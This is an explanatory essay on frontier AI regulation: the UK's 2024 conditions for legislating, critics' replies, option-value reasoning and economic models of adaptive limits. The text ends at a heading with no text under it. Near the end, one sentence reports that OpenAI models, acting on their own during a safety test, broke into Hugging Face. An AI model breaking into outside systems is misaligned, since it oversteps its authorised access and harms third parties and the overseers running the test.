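# Whether the most advanced AI models need binding laws, and the case for waiting

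## Which AI systems are meant, and what a binding law would change

Frontier AI regulation means laws, proposed or in force, that place duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments disagree about how much of it they need and how soon. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws. The UK government said in 2024 that every country would eventually need them but that acting too early could do harm, and in December 2026 the UK still has none. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected new calls for a law, saying it could cut Britain off from the newest models. Less than three weeks earlier, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs from three parties had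 identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Their suggested remedies included a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

### Frontier models and who builds them

Most AI software does one job, such as sorting email or reading chest X-rays. The developer of a general-purpose model trains it on a very large body of text, images and computer code, and the same model can then translate a letter, write software, summarise a contract or work through a long task on a computer with little supervision. The committee also distinguishes between AI that serves many purposes and AI that performs one specific task, and adds that AI's full potential is still unclear.

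This matters for law because a regulator can test the X-ray program against its one purpose, but nobody, including the developer, can list in advance everything a general-purpose model may do. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own. That skill is equally useful for repairing software and for attacking it. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, the episode led a White House otherwise hostile to AI regulation to explore government review of models before release.

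A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The definition is relative, so a model can drop out of the class without changing. Legislators need something measurable, and they mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Some add the developer's revenue. A legal duty applies above a set level, called the threshold. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Mythos is not among the three, and the count is rough because developers seldom publish the figure, but the order of magnitude is right, with tens of models rather than thousands.

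Few companies can build the most advanced AI models. CSIS attributes this to the computing resources, technical expertise and ability to raise money that are required, and names Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among the firms that appear in every legislative negotiation. S.B. 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, would have applied to models whose training compute alone cost at least $100 million. The committee observes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. The UK has no general-purpose developer of its own, and Smith (2026) uses this to argue against British regulation in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. A British frontier law would therefore fall almost entirely on foreign companies, and much of the case for waiting depends on this.

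### Developers and deployers

Suppose a building society puts a chat assistant on its website to answer questions about mortgages, and pays the company that trained the underlying model for access to it. That company is the developer. The building society is the deployer, a term that covers anyone who builds a model into a product or uses it in their own work.

If the assistant quotes the wrong interest rate, the building society can correct it, and the financial regulator knows which firm to contact. But if the underlying model can also give competent help with breaking into a hospital's network, the building society can do very little, because it cannot retrain the model and has probably never tested for the ability. Many other deployers pay for the same model, and only the developer is in a position to find the ability and guard against it for all of them at once.

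One company can have both roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also sells ChatGPT. Developers also commonly use a new model inside the company before any customer sees it, and the committee lists weak controls on that internal use as one of its ten gaps.

### The ladder of controls

Controls over a developer range from rules the company sets for itself to a statute written for it. Pre-release testing can illustrate what each level of control adds. It means examining a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before the developer offers it to customers.

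Company policy is the least binding arrangement. The developer tests its models because its managers have decided to. They choose the tests, only they see the results, and they can stop testing without telling anyone.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise. A company may publish a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks it will look for and what it will do if it finds them, or it may sign a joint pledge such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which have 20 signatories by CSIS's count. Employees, customers and journalists can then compare what the company does with what it promised, but breaking the promise does not in itself carry a legal penalty.

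Agreements to let a government test models belong on this step too. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the UK government founded in 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has more than 100 technical specialists. It tests frontier models by agreement with developers and is not a regulator. In October 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Ministers could lose that access, and the committee complains that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's.

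Guidance is a public body's written description of good practice. It gives companies a shared standard, and a company that ignores it is expected to explain why, though it has broken no law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a stronger version. Signing it is voluntary, but the code explains how a company can meet binding duties.

Existing law has courts and penalties behind it. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) lists data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety among the fields that already cover AI in Britain, and the laws on negligence and computer misuse apply too. Nobody wrote these laws with developers' testing in mind. A court might decide that a developer who skipped a test was negligent, but only after somebody has suffered harm and sued. It is much less clear that any general rule requires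 the developer to run the test. Existing law also tends to apply at the point where people use AI, which ministers have favoured. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would receive statutory powers, the minister replied that the existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That is sensible for the mortgage assistant, but "most" leaves room for exceptions, and in September 2026 a government spokesperson told Business Quarter that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient".

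Existing law can be harsh. According to CSIS, the US government used an export control directive on 12 June 2026 to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Few provisions in any frontier law are as abrupt. The ladder ranks controls by how closely they are tailored to frontier developers, not by severity.

A dedicated statute is the strongest option. It creates binding law, here meaning a legal duty that a regulator or court enforces and that a company cannot drop at will. Such a statute can contain several different powers, and legislators have been much more willing to grant some than others.

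The mildest binding law would require developers to disclose information, for example by publishing their safety frameworks or telling the authorities about serious incidents. Many companies already promise to do this, but a law would remove their freedom to stop. CSIS finds that American states have largely settled on this approach, since the bills that mirrored existing industry practice became law and the more demanding ones failed.

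A right of inspection lets someone other than the developer check. In Britain, an official body could demand a model for testing, where AISI now has to ask. Legislators elsewhere have hesitated over even a weaker version, which would require developers to hire outside evaluators. Drafts of the California and New York laws included this requirement, but the final versions did not, according to CSIS. Illinois kept it in a bill approved by mid-2026.

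A penalty makes it costly to ignore the other duties. It also lets a regulator fine a developer for a missing test or a late report even if no one has been hurt, whereas a negligence claim requires harm. If the worry is rare and very large harms, this is arguably the most important difference between existing law and a dedicated statute.

A law might also let an authority stop a model, either by holding back or restricting its release or by ordering the shutdown of a system already running. The first power is roughly what the committee means when it lists the lack of powers to "restrict or halt deployment". S.B. 1047 contained a shutdown provision, but the governor of California vetoed the bill, and CSIS finds no such provision in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Shutdown powers were proposed again in 2026, in two measures that are not law. *US government to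 consider AI Kill Switch law* (Scroxton, 2026) describes a bill from two congressmen that would let the US government shut down rogue models in an emergency. In Britain, an amendment to a cyber security bill, moved by the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel, would allow regulations to give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them.

Some developers, especially Chinese ones, release open-weight models, meaning they publish the trained parameters for anyone to copy and run. However a law is drafted, a power to stop a release can't bring back copies that people have already made. The committee therefore treats the lack of safeguards before an irreversible release as a separate gap from the lack of a power to halt one.

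The British dispute is about which step of the ladder testing belongs on. Hardly anyone in it opposes testing itself. The government pays for AISI, and the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, wants testing before release to become the norm. But in December, according to Constantin, Reynolds rejected making independent testing a legal duty, which he thought would be counter-productive.

### Statutes, enabling acts and secondary legislation

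In the UK, a bill becomes a statute, called an Act of Parliament, when the House of Commons and the House of Lords have agreed the text and the monarch has assented. This process is slow, and changing a single number in an Act may mean repeating it. Parliament therefore often passes an enabling act, which sets aims and powers and lets ministers or regulators fill in the detailed duties through secondary legislation, the rules they make under those powers. Similarly, in the US, Congress passes a law and a federal agency then writes the regulations. Secondary legislation is faster to make, but Parliament has less control over it because it can usually only accept or reject the rules, not amend them.

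The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. According to a UK government factsheet, it will let regulators designate "critical suppliers", who must then meet security requirements, and secondary legislation will set out the duties on managing supply-chain risks. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment about AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to come. Smith, writing in opposition, reads the same clause as granting very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refuse. On this reading, the bill could cover a developer simply because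 an energy company used its model.

Both descriptions may be fair, because an enabling power can be wide while ministers' first planned use of it is narrow. Until ministers write the regulations, no one can say how many developers the clause will affect. This uncertainty is also why Smith objects to how little time Parliament had to examine it. The bill had not completed its passage by early December. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered Lords amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

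### Where dedicated frontier law exists

The table covers only laws aimed at developers of the most capable models. Its EU and US entries are based mainly on a CSIS comparison that runs to June 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Dedicated frontier law in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Yes: the AI Act (2024), with its heaviest model duties starting at 10^25 operations |
| California | Yes: S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, mainly a disclosure law |
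| New York | Yes: the RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, close to California's in scope |
| US federal government | No: voluntary pre-release access to models; bills proposed |
| UK | No: AISI tests by agreement; a pending cyber security bill might reach some developers |
| China | No single frontier statute; binding rules on public generative AI services since 2023 |

The Chinese entry fits the table least well because China's 2023 rules cover frontier developers only as part of a broader group. They apply to services that generate text, images and similar content for the public, whatever the size of the model.

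### The question

Every jurisdiction in the table already regulates AI in some way. For example, a British firm that mishandles personal data through a chatbot is breaking existing law. The question is whether to add binding duties on the developers of frontier models, and if so when.

Someone can believe that a frontier law is bound to come and still think 2026 is too early, which was more or less the UK's position in 2024. In October 2026 Narayan promised, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that "we will legislate wherever necessary". Reynolds's refusal eight weeks later did not strictly contradict that promise, but his reasons had little to do with whether the risks were understood. He spoke of losing access to the models, and said that no single country could pass such a law on its own. A government that wants to wait for better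 evidence has to argue instead that the evidence will arrive in time to be useful, and that existing law and voluntary commitments will be adequate until then.

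## The UK's 2024 position: binding rules expected, but only on stated conditions

In October 2023, a week before the first international summit on AI safety, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the UK's answer to the dangers was "not to rush to regulate". He wanted to encourage innovation, and he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". But he refused to rely on the companies "marking their own homework". Nobody else was then testing their models, and the companies had an incentive to release them quickly, so he set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI).

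Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, gave MPs a more practical reason for waiting that December, recorded in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). She said every nation would eventually have to legislate, but a British law takes about a year to pass and the next models were due within six months. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, asked how a one-clause bill requiring regulators to have regard to the government's own principles could stifle innovation. Donelan did not really answer, saying only that a bill on that one aspect of AI would be peculiar.

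The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the full argument on 6 February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government's response to a consultation on its March 2023 AI white paper. Section 5.2 (paragraphs 57 to 79) is about the developers of "highly capable general-purpose" systems, a category roughly equivalent to frontier models. Most of the section argues for a law that the government then declined to introduce.

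### Why developers were a special case

The white paper had given existing regulators principles, such as safety, transparency and fairness, to apply in their own fields. The department still thought this approach was right for the large majority of AI systems, because the risk depends on where and how people use them.

General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. The department imagined one model running automated processes in both healthcare and recruitment. If the model is biased, both services may discriminate, and neither field's regulator is responsible for the model itself. Existing rules mostly bind the deployer, which may be poorly placed to find the fault, as in the department's example of a fictional accountancy firm that bought a biased recruitment tool. Data protection and competition law can apply to developers in some cases, but the department admitted that many regulators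 "can struggle to enforce existing rules" against them. It concluded that developers "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities", even though their systems present some of the greatest potential risk.

This conclusion described the law as it stood in February 2024, so even a reader who thinks the extreme risks are exaggerated could accept all of it.

### Voluntary measures now, a law later

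In the meantime, the department relied on promises from AI companies. Seven had published their safety policies at Donelan's request before the summit, and leading developers had pledged to give AISI priority access to their systems. The department said its first challenge was to learn more, and that voluntary action would let it find out what worked before legislating.

The department acknowledged that the voluntary approach might fail. The companies were competing intensely, their commercial incentives might not match the public good, and voluntary arrangements would become much harder to manage if more firms began building advanced AI systems. In paragraph 60, it wrote that such measures could well prove "incommensurate to the risk". It therefore expected all jurisdictions to want mandatory measures in time. It outlined possible duties on transparency, risk management and corporate governance,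 which would apply above thresholds that changed as the technology developed.

In paragraph 76, the department predicted that the challenges of AI "will ultimately require legislative action in every country", but only "once understanding of risk has matured". It argued against legislating sooner because early rules might fail to address the real risks, quickly go out of date, or stifle innovation and so deprive people of AI's benefits.

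Waiting for more knowledge clearly reduces only the danger that a law will miss the real risks. If models are still changing as quickly in 2030, a law passed then will become outdated as fast as one passed in 2024, so the worry about outdated rules is mainly a reason to make a law easy to amend, whenever Parliament passes it. A binding duty also puts some burden on innovation whenever it takes effect, and waiting reduces that burden only if the evidence gathered meanwhile lets drafters write a narrower duty.

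The department said these dangers applied "even if" the measures were "highly targeted", but section 5.2 gives no example to support this strong claim. Donelan's example before the committee had been the EU's AI Act, a broad law covering many kinds of AI. It provides little evidence about the effects of a narrower rule, such as requiring a handful of developers to submit their models for testing.

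### The five conditions

The rest of paragraph 76 explains when the government would change its mind. The table puts its five conditions in plain words.

| Condition for legislating | What paragraph 76 leaves open |
|---|---|
| Existing mitigations are no longer adequate | How much remaining risk is too much |
| The government has identified a targeted intervention that would reduce the risks | Which risks, and which duties |
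| The government is not sufficiently confident that all relevant parties will implement voluntary measures effectively | How much confidence is sufficient, and whether one company's failure is enough |
| Existing legal powers cannot effectively mitigate the risks | Who reviews those powers, and by when |
| The government is confident that a law would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition | What counts as "significantly" and "unduly" |

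The government itself judges whether each condition has been met. AISI can supply evidence, but it belongs to the same department. No outside body has to agree, and the paragraph does not require ministers to publish an assessment or to make one by a certain date. Ministers always decide which bills to put before Parliament, but these ministers had chosen to announce conditions, so it is reasonable to ask whether the conditions constrained them.

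None of the five conditions has a date or a measure. In January 2024 Tech Monitor, following the *Financial Times*, reported that the government would soon publish "tests" for new AI laws. The scenarios under discussion included a major developer breaking its safety commitments, and AISI missing a risk in a new system which then spread after release. An outsider could in principle check whether either had happened. In reply to a written question about how ministers would choose the criteria, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology named none and said that details would follow in the white paper response. Neither event appears among the conditions in paragraph 76, which depend on the government's own confidence and assessment.

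The wording suggests that all five conditions must hold at once. The department joined them with "and", said it would "only" consider a law if voluntary measures and existing powers fell short, and added the requirement about innovation as a final step before legislating. Even if all five were met, the department said only that the government "would consider" legislating. A minister can therefore cite the conditions as a reason not to introduce a bill, even though meeting them would not commit the government to introducing one.

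The conditions also overlap. "Existing mitigations" presumably means voluntary measures plus existing law, so finding them inadequate seems much the same as finding that each falls short. But the condition on voluntary measures concerns whether companies will implement them effectively, not whether the measures are strong enough. Suppose all developers keep their promises, but none of those promises covers the use of a dangerous model inside the company. Although the mitigations would be inadequate, the government could be confident that companies were keeping their promises, so on a literal reading it could not consider a law. Probably nobody intended this, and a sympathetic reader can stretch "effectively" to cover the strength of the promises too. Still, weak promises were the worry in paragraph 60, and paragraph 76 does not clearly provide for them.

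It matters more that the conditions treat doubt about voluntary measures differently from doubt about a law. To legislate, the government need only lack confidence in voluntary measures, but it must be confident that a law would work without unacceptable downsides. A minister who is unsure of both therefore has to wait. The department described AI's progress as "rapid and uncertain", so its conditions made waiting the default for as long as the uncertainty lasted. That default may be defensible, for instance if bad laws are hard to repeal, but it depends on the view that uncertainty favours waiting. That view is the point in dispute, and the conditions include no argument for it.

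Some of the conditions were already close to being met, by the department's own account. It had said that many legal frameworks "may not effectively mitigate the risks", and that voluntary measures might prove too weak. But it lacked a worked-out intervention and the confidence that one would be worthwhile. The response lists ten groups of unsettled questions, including which risks to address, which duties to impose and when to intervene. Some of the answers depended on new facts about AI, but much of this was ordinary policy work that officials could do or put off. A government that preferred to wait could therefore keep one of its own conditions unmet by not designing a law. The department did promise to publish expert discussion papers, and to give an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024.

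### Could the prediction turn out to be false?

The UK's 2024 claim that countries will legislate once their understanding has matured is compatible with anything that might happen, because it includes no way of telling whether understanding is mature. If a country legislates, one can say either that its understanding had matured or that it acted too soon, and if it never legislates, one can say that its understanding has not matured yet.

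Understanding might count as mature when evaluators can reliably predict a model's dangerous capabilities before testing it, which the department acknowledged developers could not always do. Or it might count as mature when experts agree on the warning signs of a catastrophe. Four days before the response came out, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) reported that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic risk, and called this an "intelligence blind spot". A standard of this kind would make the prediction that binding rules will be needed testable, because a country might meet the standard and find that its existing law was good enough.

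The clause about maturity in paragraph 76 is supposed to show people when the waiting will end, and it cannot do so if nobody can check whether that time has come. That would be a problem even in a statement of policy, where nobody expects ministers to write falsifiable hypotheses.

If the government was waiting to learn whether the risks justified a law, it could not already know that every country would need one, because better understanding might show that the risks were small. By making that prediction, the department treated the need for a law as settled and left open only the law's content and timing. Yet the conditions about existing mitigations, voluntary measures and legal powers all concern whether a law is needed at all. The two positions are consistent only if the department expected those conditions to be met eventually, in which case it had little reason to delay drafting until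 they were.

### The replies of 2024

Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, responded in *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*. They welcomed the government's targeted approach and its prediction that binding rules would be needed, but called its conditions for acting "extremely broadly defined", with "no clear target for the government to aim for". They argued that information about AI would always be incomplete, so there would "never be a perfect time to act". They wanted sharper conditions, a timetable for checking them, and a decision about which open questions had to be answered before work on a bill began. They also proposed acting at once where the need was already clear, above all by putting AISI's access to models into law. They disclosed that Whittlestone had been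 seconded to the department one day a week, advising the teams that worked on AI regulation.

Their argument shows that uncertainty about the details is a poor reason not to start, particularly when they expected the process to take several years. It does not show that Parliament should have passed a complete frontier AI law in 2024.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was harsher. Its associate director Michael Birtwistle called the government's approach "all eyes, no hands", because ministers had funded ways to monitor the risks without taking powers to prevent or respond to them (Ada Lovelace Institute (2024)). He warned that legislating only after further conditions were met risked being "too little, too late". A bill would probably take a year or more to become law, and in about that time ChatGPT had gone from a niche research area to the most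 quickly adopted digital product in history. Birtwistle did not want Britain to wait until companies stopped cooperating, or until there was a scandal like the Post Office's, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of branch managers.

Donelan had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact about parliamentary time. She reasoned that since a law takes a year and new models arrive every few months, ministers should act by quicker means. This was a good reason to found AISI without waiting for a statute, but it is a much weaker reason to postpone the statute. If ministers begin legislating only when voluntary measures have visibly failed, the country goes at least another year without protection they have just found necessary.

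Critics also disputed the claim that delay helps innovation. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones told PoliticsHome, in *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*, that people adopting or developing AI wanted to know now which rules they would have to follow. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK government response to AI regulation white paper consultation*, was "not sure we should wait for AI risks to mature". This slightly misreads the response, which referred to understanding maturing, not the risks. But the two may be hard to separate if people come to understand a risk mainly by seeing the harm. Rogoyski expected "a couple of years" to pass before any statutory duty, and more than two and a half years later there was still no general one.

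The case for waiting also had independent support. The same Lords committee that complained of a blind spot thought extensive legislation aimed solely at large language models was "not currently appropriate", because the technology was too new and the risk of stifling innovation too great. But the committee also called it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms, and wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. One can think it too early for a comprehensive code and still favour a single binding duty. Paragraph 76 hardly distinguishes that option from the rest.

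In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) asked the government to say more about what would trigger a decision to legislate, but did not call for an immediate bill. The MPs suggested model performance and training compute as possible criteria, and recommended quarterly reports to Parliament on whether the criteria had been met. This would have kept the policy of waiting while letting outsiders follow its progress.

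Ministers defended themselves mainly by warning against haste. In *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, the press release that accompanied the response, the government promised not to "rush to legislate" or risk "quick-fix" rules that would soon be outdated or ineffective. The release included praise from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Amazon, companies that might otherwise have faced new duties. The Alan Turing Institute and the Royal Statistical Society also welcomed the response.

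The junior minister Viscount Camrose (2024) made the case for waiting most fully, in the Lords debates on the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, a backbencher's bill to create a new AI authority. He said in May that there was "a real advantage to waiting for the right moment" and then passing judicious legislation against specific risks, instead of "blanket legislation". This was a reasonable answer to a bill that covered all of AI, but not to the think tank's request for a narrow duty on a few developers, which his own department had also proposed in outline. Camrose also did not say how anyone would recognise the right moment.

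Greg Clark supported waiting, and thought the EU was legislating before it knew what legislation it needed. But he told PoliticsHome that ministers would have to move faster if companies stopped complying with the regulators' approach, or if "some gap in regulatory powers" emerged. He trusted the department's new central team to watch for both. The government's response, published the same day, had already said that general-purpose models did not fit within any single regulator's remit, which might leave risks without effective mitigation.

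## When it pays to wait for more evidence, and when it does not

Camrose left open the question of how to recognise the right moment to legislate. Two older ideas help with it, one from the study of technology and the other from the economics of conservation.

### Collingridge's dilemma and option value

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. When a technology is new, a government can easily change its course, but nobody knows which changes it needs. By the time the harms are plain, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, so that a government could still fix its mistakes once it discovered them. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and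 Reactions* similarly recommends adaptive regulation, which has a built-in procedure for changing the rules as evidence arrives, as the default for new technologies.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the case for acting can weaken even as the evidence improves. In their pandemic analogy, closing the borders does most good in the first weeks, when people know least about the disease, and may do very little once the virus is everywhere. Similarly, a duty to test open-weight models is useful before they are published, but the copies can't be recalled afterwards. The analogy is limited, though, because a frontier law passed in 2030 would be too late for models already in circulation but would still cover every later model.

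The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting in a 1974 article on environmental preservation. They considered land that its owner could preserve or develop. Development would be permanent, and the owner would later learn more about what the land was worth. They showed that taking an irreversible step means losing the chance to decide later with better information. This loss is easy to overlook, and it matters even to someone with no special dislike of risk.

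Suppose a dam would bring benefits of 10 and flood a valley. The valley is worth either nothing or 16, with equal probability, and a survey next year will show which. Its average value is 8, so building now has an expected gain of 2. Waiting has an expected gain of 5, because the builder gains 10 if the valley proves worthless and otherwise doesn't build. The difference of 3 is the option value, the gain from keeping the decision open until more is known. Waiting is right if the loss from a year without the dam is less than 3. Waiting has no option value if the survey never arrives or if the builder would ignore the result.

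In the dam example only one choice is irreversible, but for a government deciding about frontier AI, both legislating and waiting can be hard to undo. A bad law may be hard to repeal because Parliament may have to pass another Act, and the regulator and the companies that have already paid to comply may prefer to keep the existing rules. Waiting may allow permanent harm, such as deaths or the spread of a dangerous model that cannot be recalled. People who favour waiting tend to focus on the first risk, and people who favour immediate law on the second. A law can at least be repealed, which is a reason to worry more about permanent harm, but only if that harm is likely enough to justify the burden of preventing it.

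### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to show how these considerations trade off. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger from frontier models is real. If it is real, there is a 10% chance that it causes harm L in each year without a law. Costs and harms are in the same unit, and the calculation simply adds the yearly chances.

One option is a detailed law in force from the start. It costs 10, including enforcement and the burden on companies, and it prevents the harm, so its expected cost is 10 whatever the size of L.

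Alternatively, the government can wait a year, after which it learns whether the danger is real. If it is not, the government does nothing, at no cost. If it is, Parliament takes another 1.5 years to pass a better-fitted law that costs only 5. The expected cost of the law is 0.2 × 5 = 1. The country goes 2.5 years without protection, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.1 × 2.5 × L, or 0.05L. The total is 1 + 0.05L.

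The government can also pass an enabling act at the start, at a cost of 2, and then wait until the truth is known. Since ministers already hold the powers, they need only 0.25 years to bring in the better-fitted rules. This cuts the time without protection to 1.25 years and the expected harm to 0.025L, so the total cost is 3 + 0.025L.

| Option | Expected cost | If L = 50 | If L = 150 | If L = 400 |
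|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 + 0.05L | 3.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Enabling act | 3 + 0.025L | 4.25 | 6.75 | 13 |
| Detailed law | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Waiting is cheapest when L is below 80, which is eight times the cost of the detailed law. The enabling act is cheapest from 80 to 280, and the detailed law is cheapest above 280. The government is equally uncertain in every column, so uncertainty by itself does not favour waiting. The UK's 2024 conditions, by contrast, made waiting the default no matter how large the possible harm was.

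The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Waiting cheapest | Enabling act cheapest | Detailed law cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | L below 80 | 80 to 280 | above 280 |
| The danger is real with probability 0.02 | below 800 | 800 to 3,160 | above 3,160 |
| The truth takes three years to come out | below 80 | 80 to 108 | above 108 |
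| The truth takes five years to come out | below 69 | never | above 69 |
| Rules under the enabling act take a year to make | below 180 | never | above 180 |
| If the danger is not real, Parliament repeals the detailed law after a year, having spent 4 of the 10 | below 80 | 80 to 88 | above 88 |

Two people who disagree only about the probability of the danger can reach opposite conclusions about whether to wait. If one thinks the danger is ten times less likely, the thresholds rise about tenfold. There are no records of past AI catastrophes that could show whose estimate is right.

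The enabling act lets a government respond sooner once it learns the truth, but it doesn't make the evidence come sooner. When evidence is slow to come, the country is exposed for years with or without the act, so a government that fears a large harm does better to legislate at once. The act is also worthwhile only if ministers can make rules quickly, within about eleven months in this example, which depends on the legal tools it gives them.

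Ease of repeal has a surprisingly large effect. In the original example, the detailed law is the best choice only above 280, largely because a mistaken law stays in place and the country pays the full 10 even when the danger turns out to be imaginary. If Parliament can easily drop the law after a year, it becomes the best choice from 88.

Some of the example's assumptions are too favorable to a new law. It assumes that existing law and voluntary commitments have no effect, but if they prevented half the harm, both thresholds would double. It also assumes that a law written before the danger is understood would work perfectly. Other assumptions are too favorable to waiting. The example assumes that conclusive evidence will arrive on time and at no cost, whether or not anyone has a duty to disclose it, and that the danger will stay the same size while the models improve.

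### What economists' models add

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which many sectors can adopt a new technology while society learns about its risks. They find that adoption should be gradual, slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster. A technology that improves quickly offers more benefits, but it can also do more damage before anyone understands it.

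Unregulated firms do not follow the best path when they bear only part of the damage they cause. According to the published abstract of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a rule that treats all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough. This somewhat supports the UK's reliance on separate regulators for separate fields. However, the paper's model is about adoption, so it applies more to deployers than to developers.

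In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways to learn what a technology does. One is to scale it up, through wider use or more powerful versions. The other is to wait, because some effects take time to appear at any scale. Scaling up may spread a dangerous technology too widely to withdraw it, while waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

In their model, a firm decides at each date how far to scale a technology, and it can never scale back. The further it scales, the more society gains if the technology is good and the more society loses if it is bad. The firm cares about the same outcomes but is more willing to take risks, for example because it may keep an outsized share of the gains or leave other people to bear part of the harm. It knows at least as much as the regulator.

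An adaptive speed limit caps how far the firm may have scaled by each date. The regulator sets the cap by working out how far she would scale if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. The cap can rise quickly after good news and stay where it is after bad news. Below it, the firm does as it likes and pays no tax or penalty.

The first theorem is that no policy does better in the worst case than the adaptive speed limit. The regulator judges policies by their worst case because she does not know how the firm learns, or exactly how its interests differ from society's. The rough reason the theorem holds is that if the firm knows no more than she does, she can do no better than to steer the technology herself, and the limit does at least as well as that. If the firm does know more, it may stay below the limit. But a firm that leans towards risk holds back only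 when it has a good reason, and society, which has more to lose, benefits from the caution at least as much as the firm does.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will want to keep to her policy later. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if she never reaches a point where some alternative would be at least as good in every case and better in some. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that also gives the best worst-case guarantee. This is useful to governments because they cannot easily bind their successors.

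These results are strong, but they depend on restrictive assumptions. The regulator must be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap completely. There must also be only one firm, which has no foreign rival beyond the regulator's reach and cannot refuse to serve her country. For frontier AI, "scale" might mean training compute, capability or the number of users, and limiting one may do little to limit the others. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would monitor them.

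Their model sets a cap from the first date and moves it as evidence arrives, so it does not support leaving developers without any binding limit until the evidence is complete. But the right cap may be so high that it stops nobody. The two economists think that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and scaling them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) recounts that a month later, OpenAI's models, acting on their own during a safety test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

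*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a simpler scheme. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to release or withdraw it. A tax equal to the harm, the obvious economic remedy for harm to others, fails when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each of them believes. The scheme still requires someone to have the authority to order a trial before there is any evidence from it.

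*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year. She can keep both promises only if safety research makes models safer fast enough, and nobody has measured how fast it does. In Gan's scenario, a developer that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the risk about every 2.9 months and would need at least 17 months to bring the most advanced model under the ceiling. If research were half as productive, no policy could keep both promises. These figures are illustrative because they come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements. Delay helps only to the extent that somebody uses the time to make models safer or to learn about them.

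None of these economists' models includes a parliament. Their regulator already has her powers and can respond as soon as she learns something. In the worked example, however, most of the difference between waiting and the enabling act comes from the 18 months it takes to pass a law.

### The dispute over evidence

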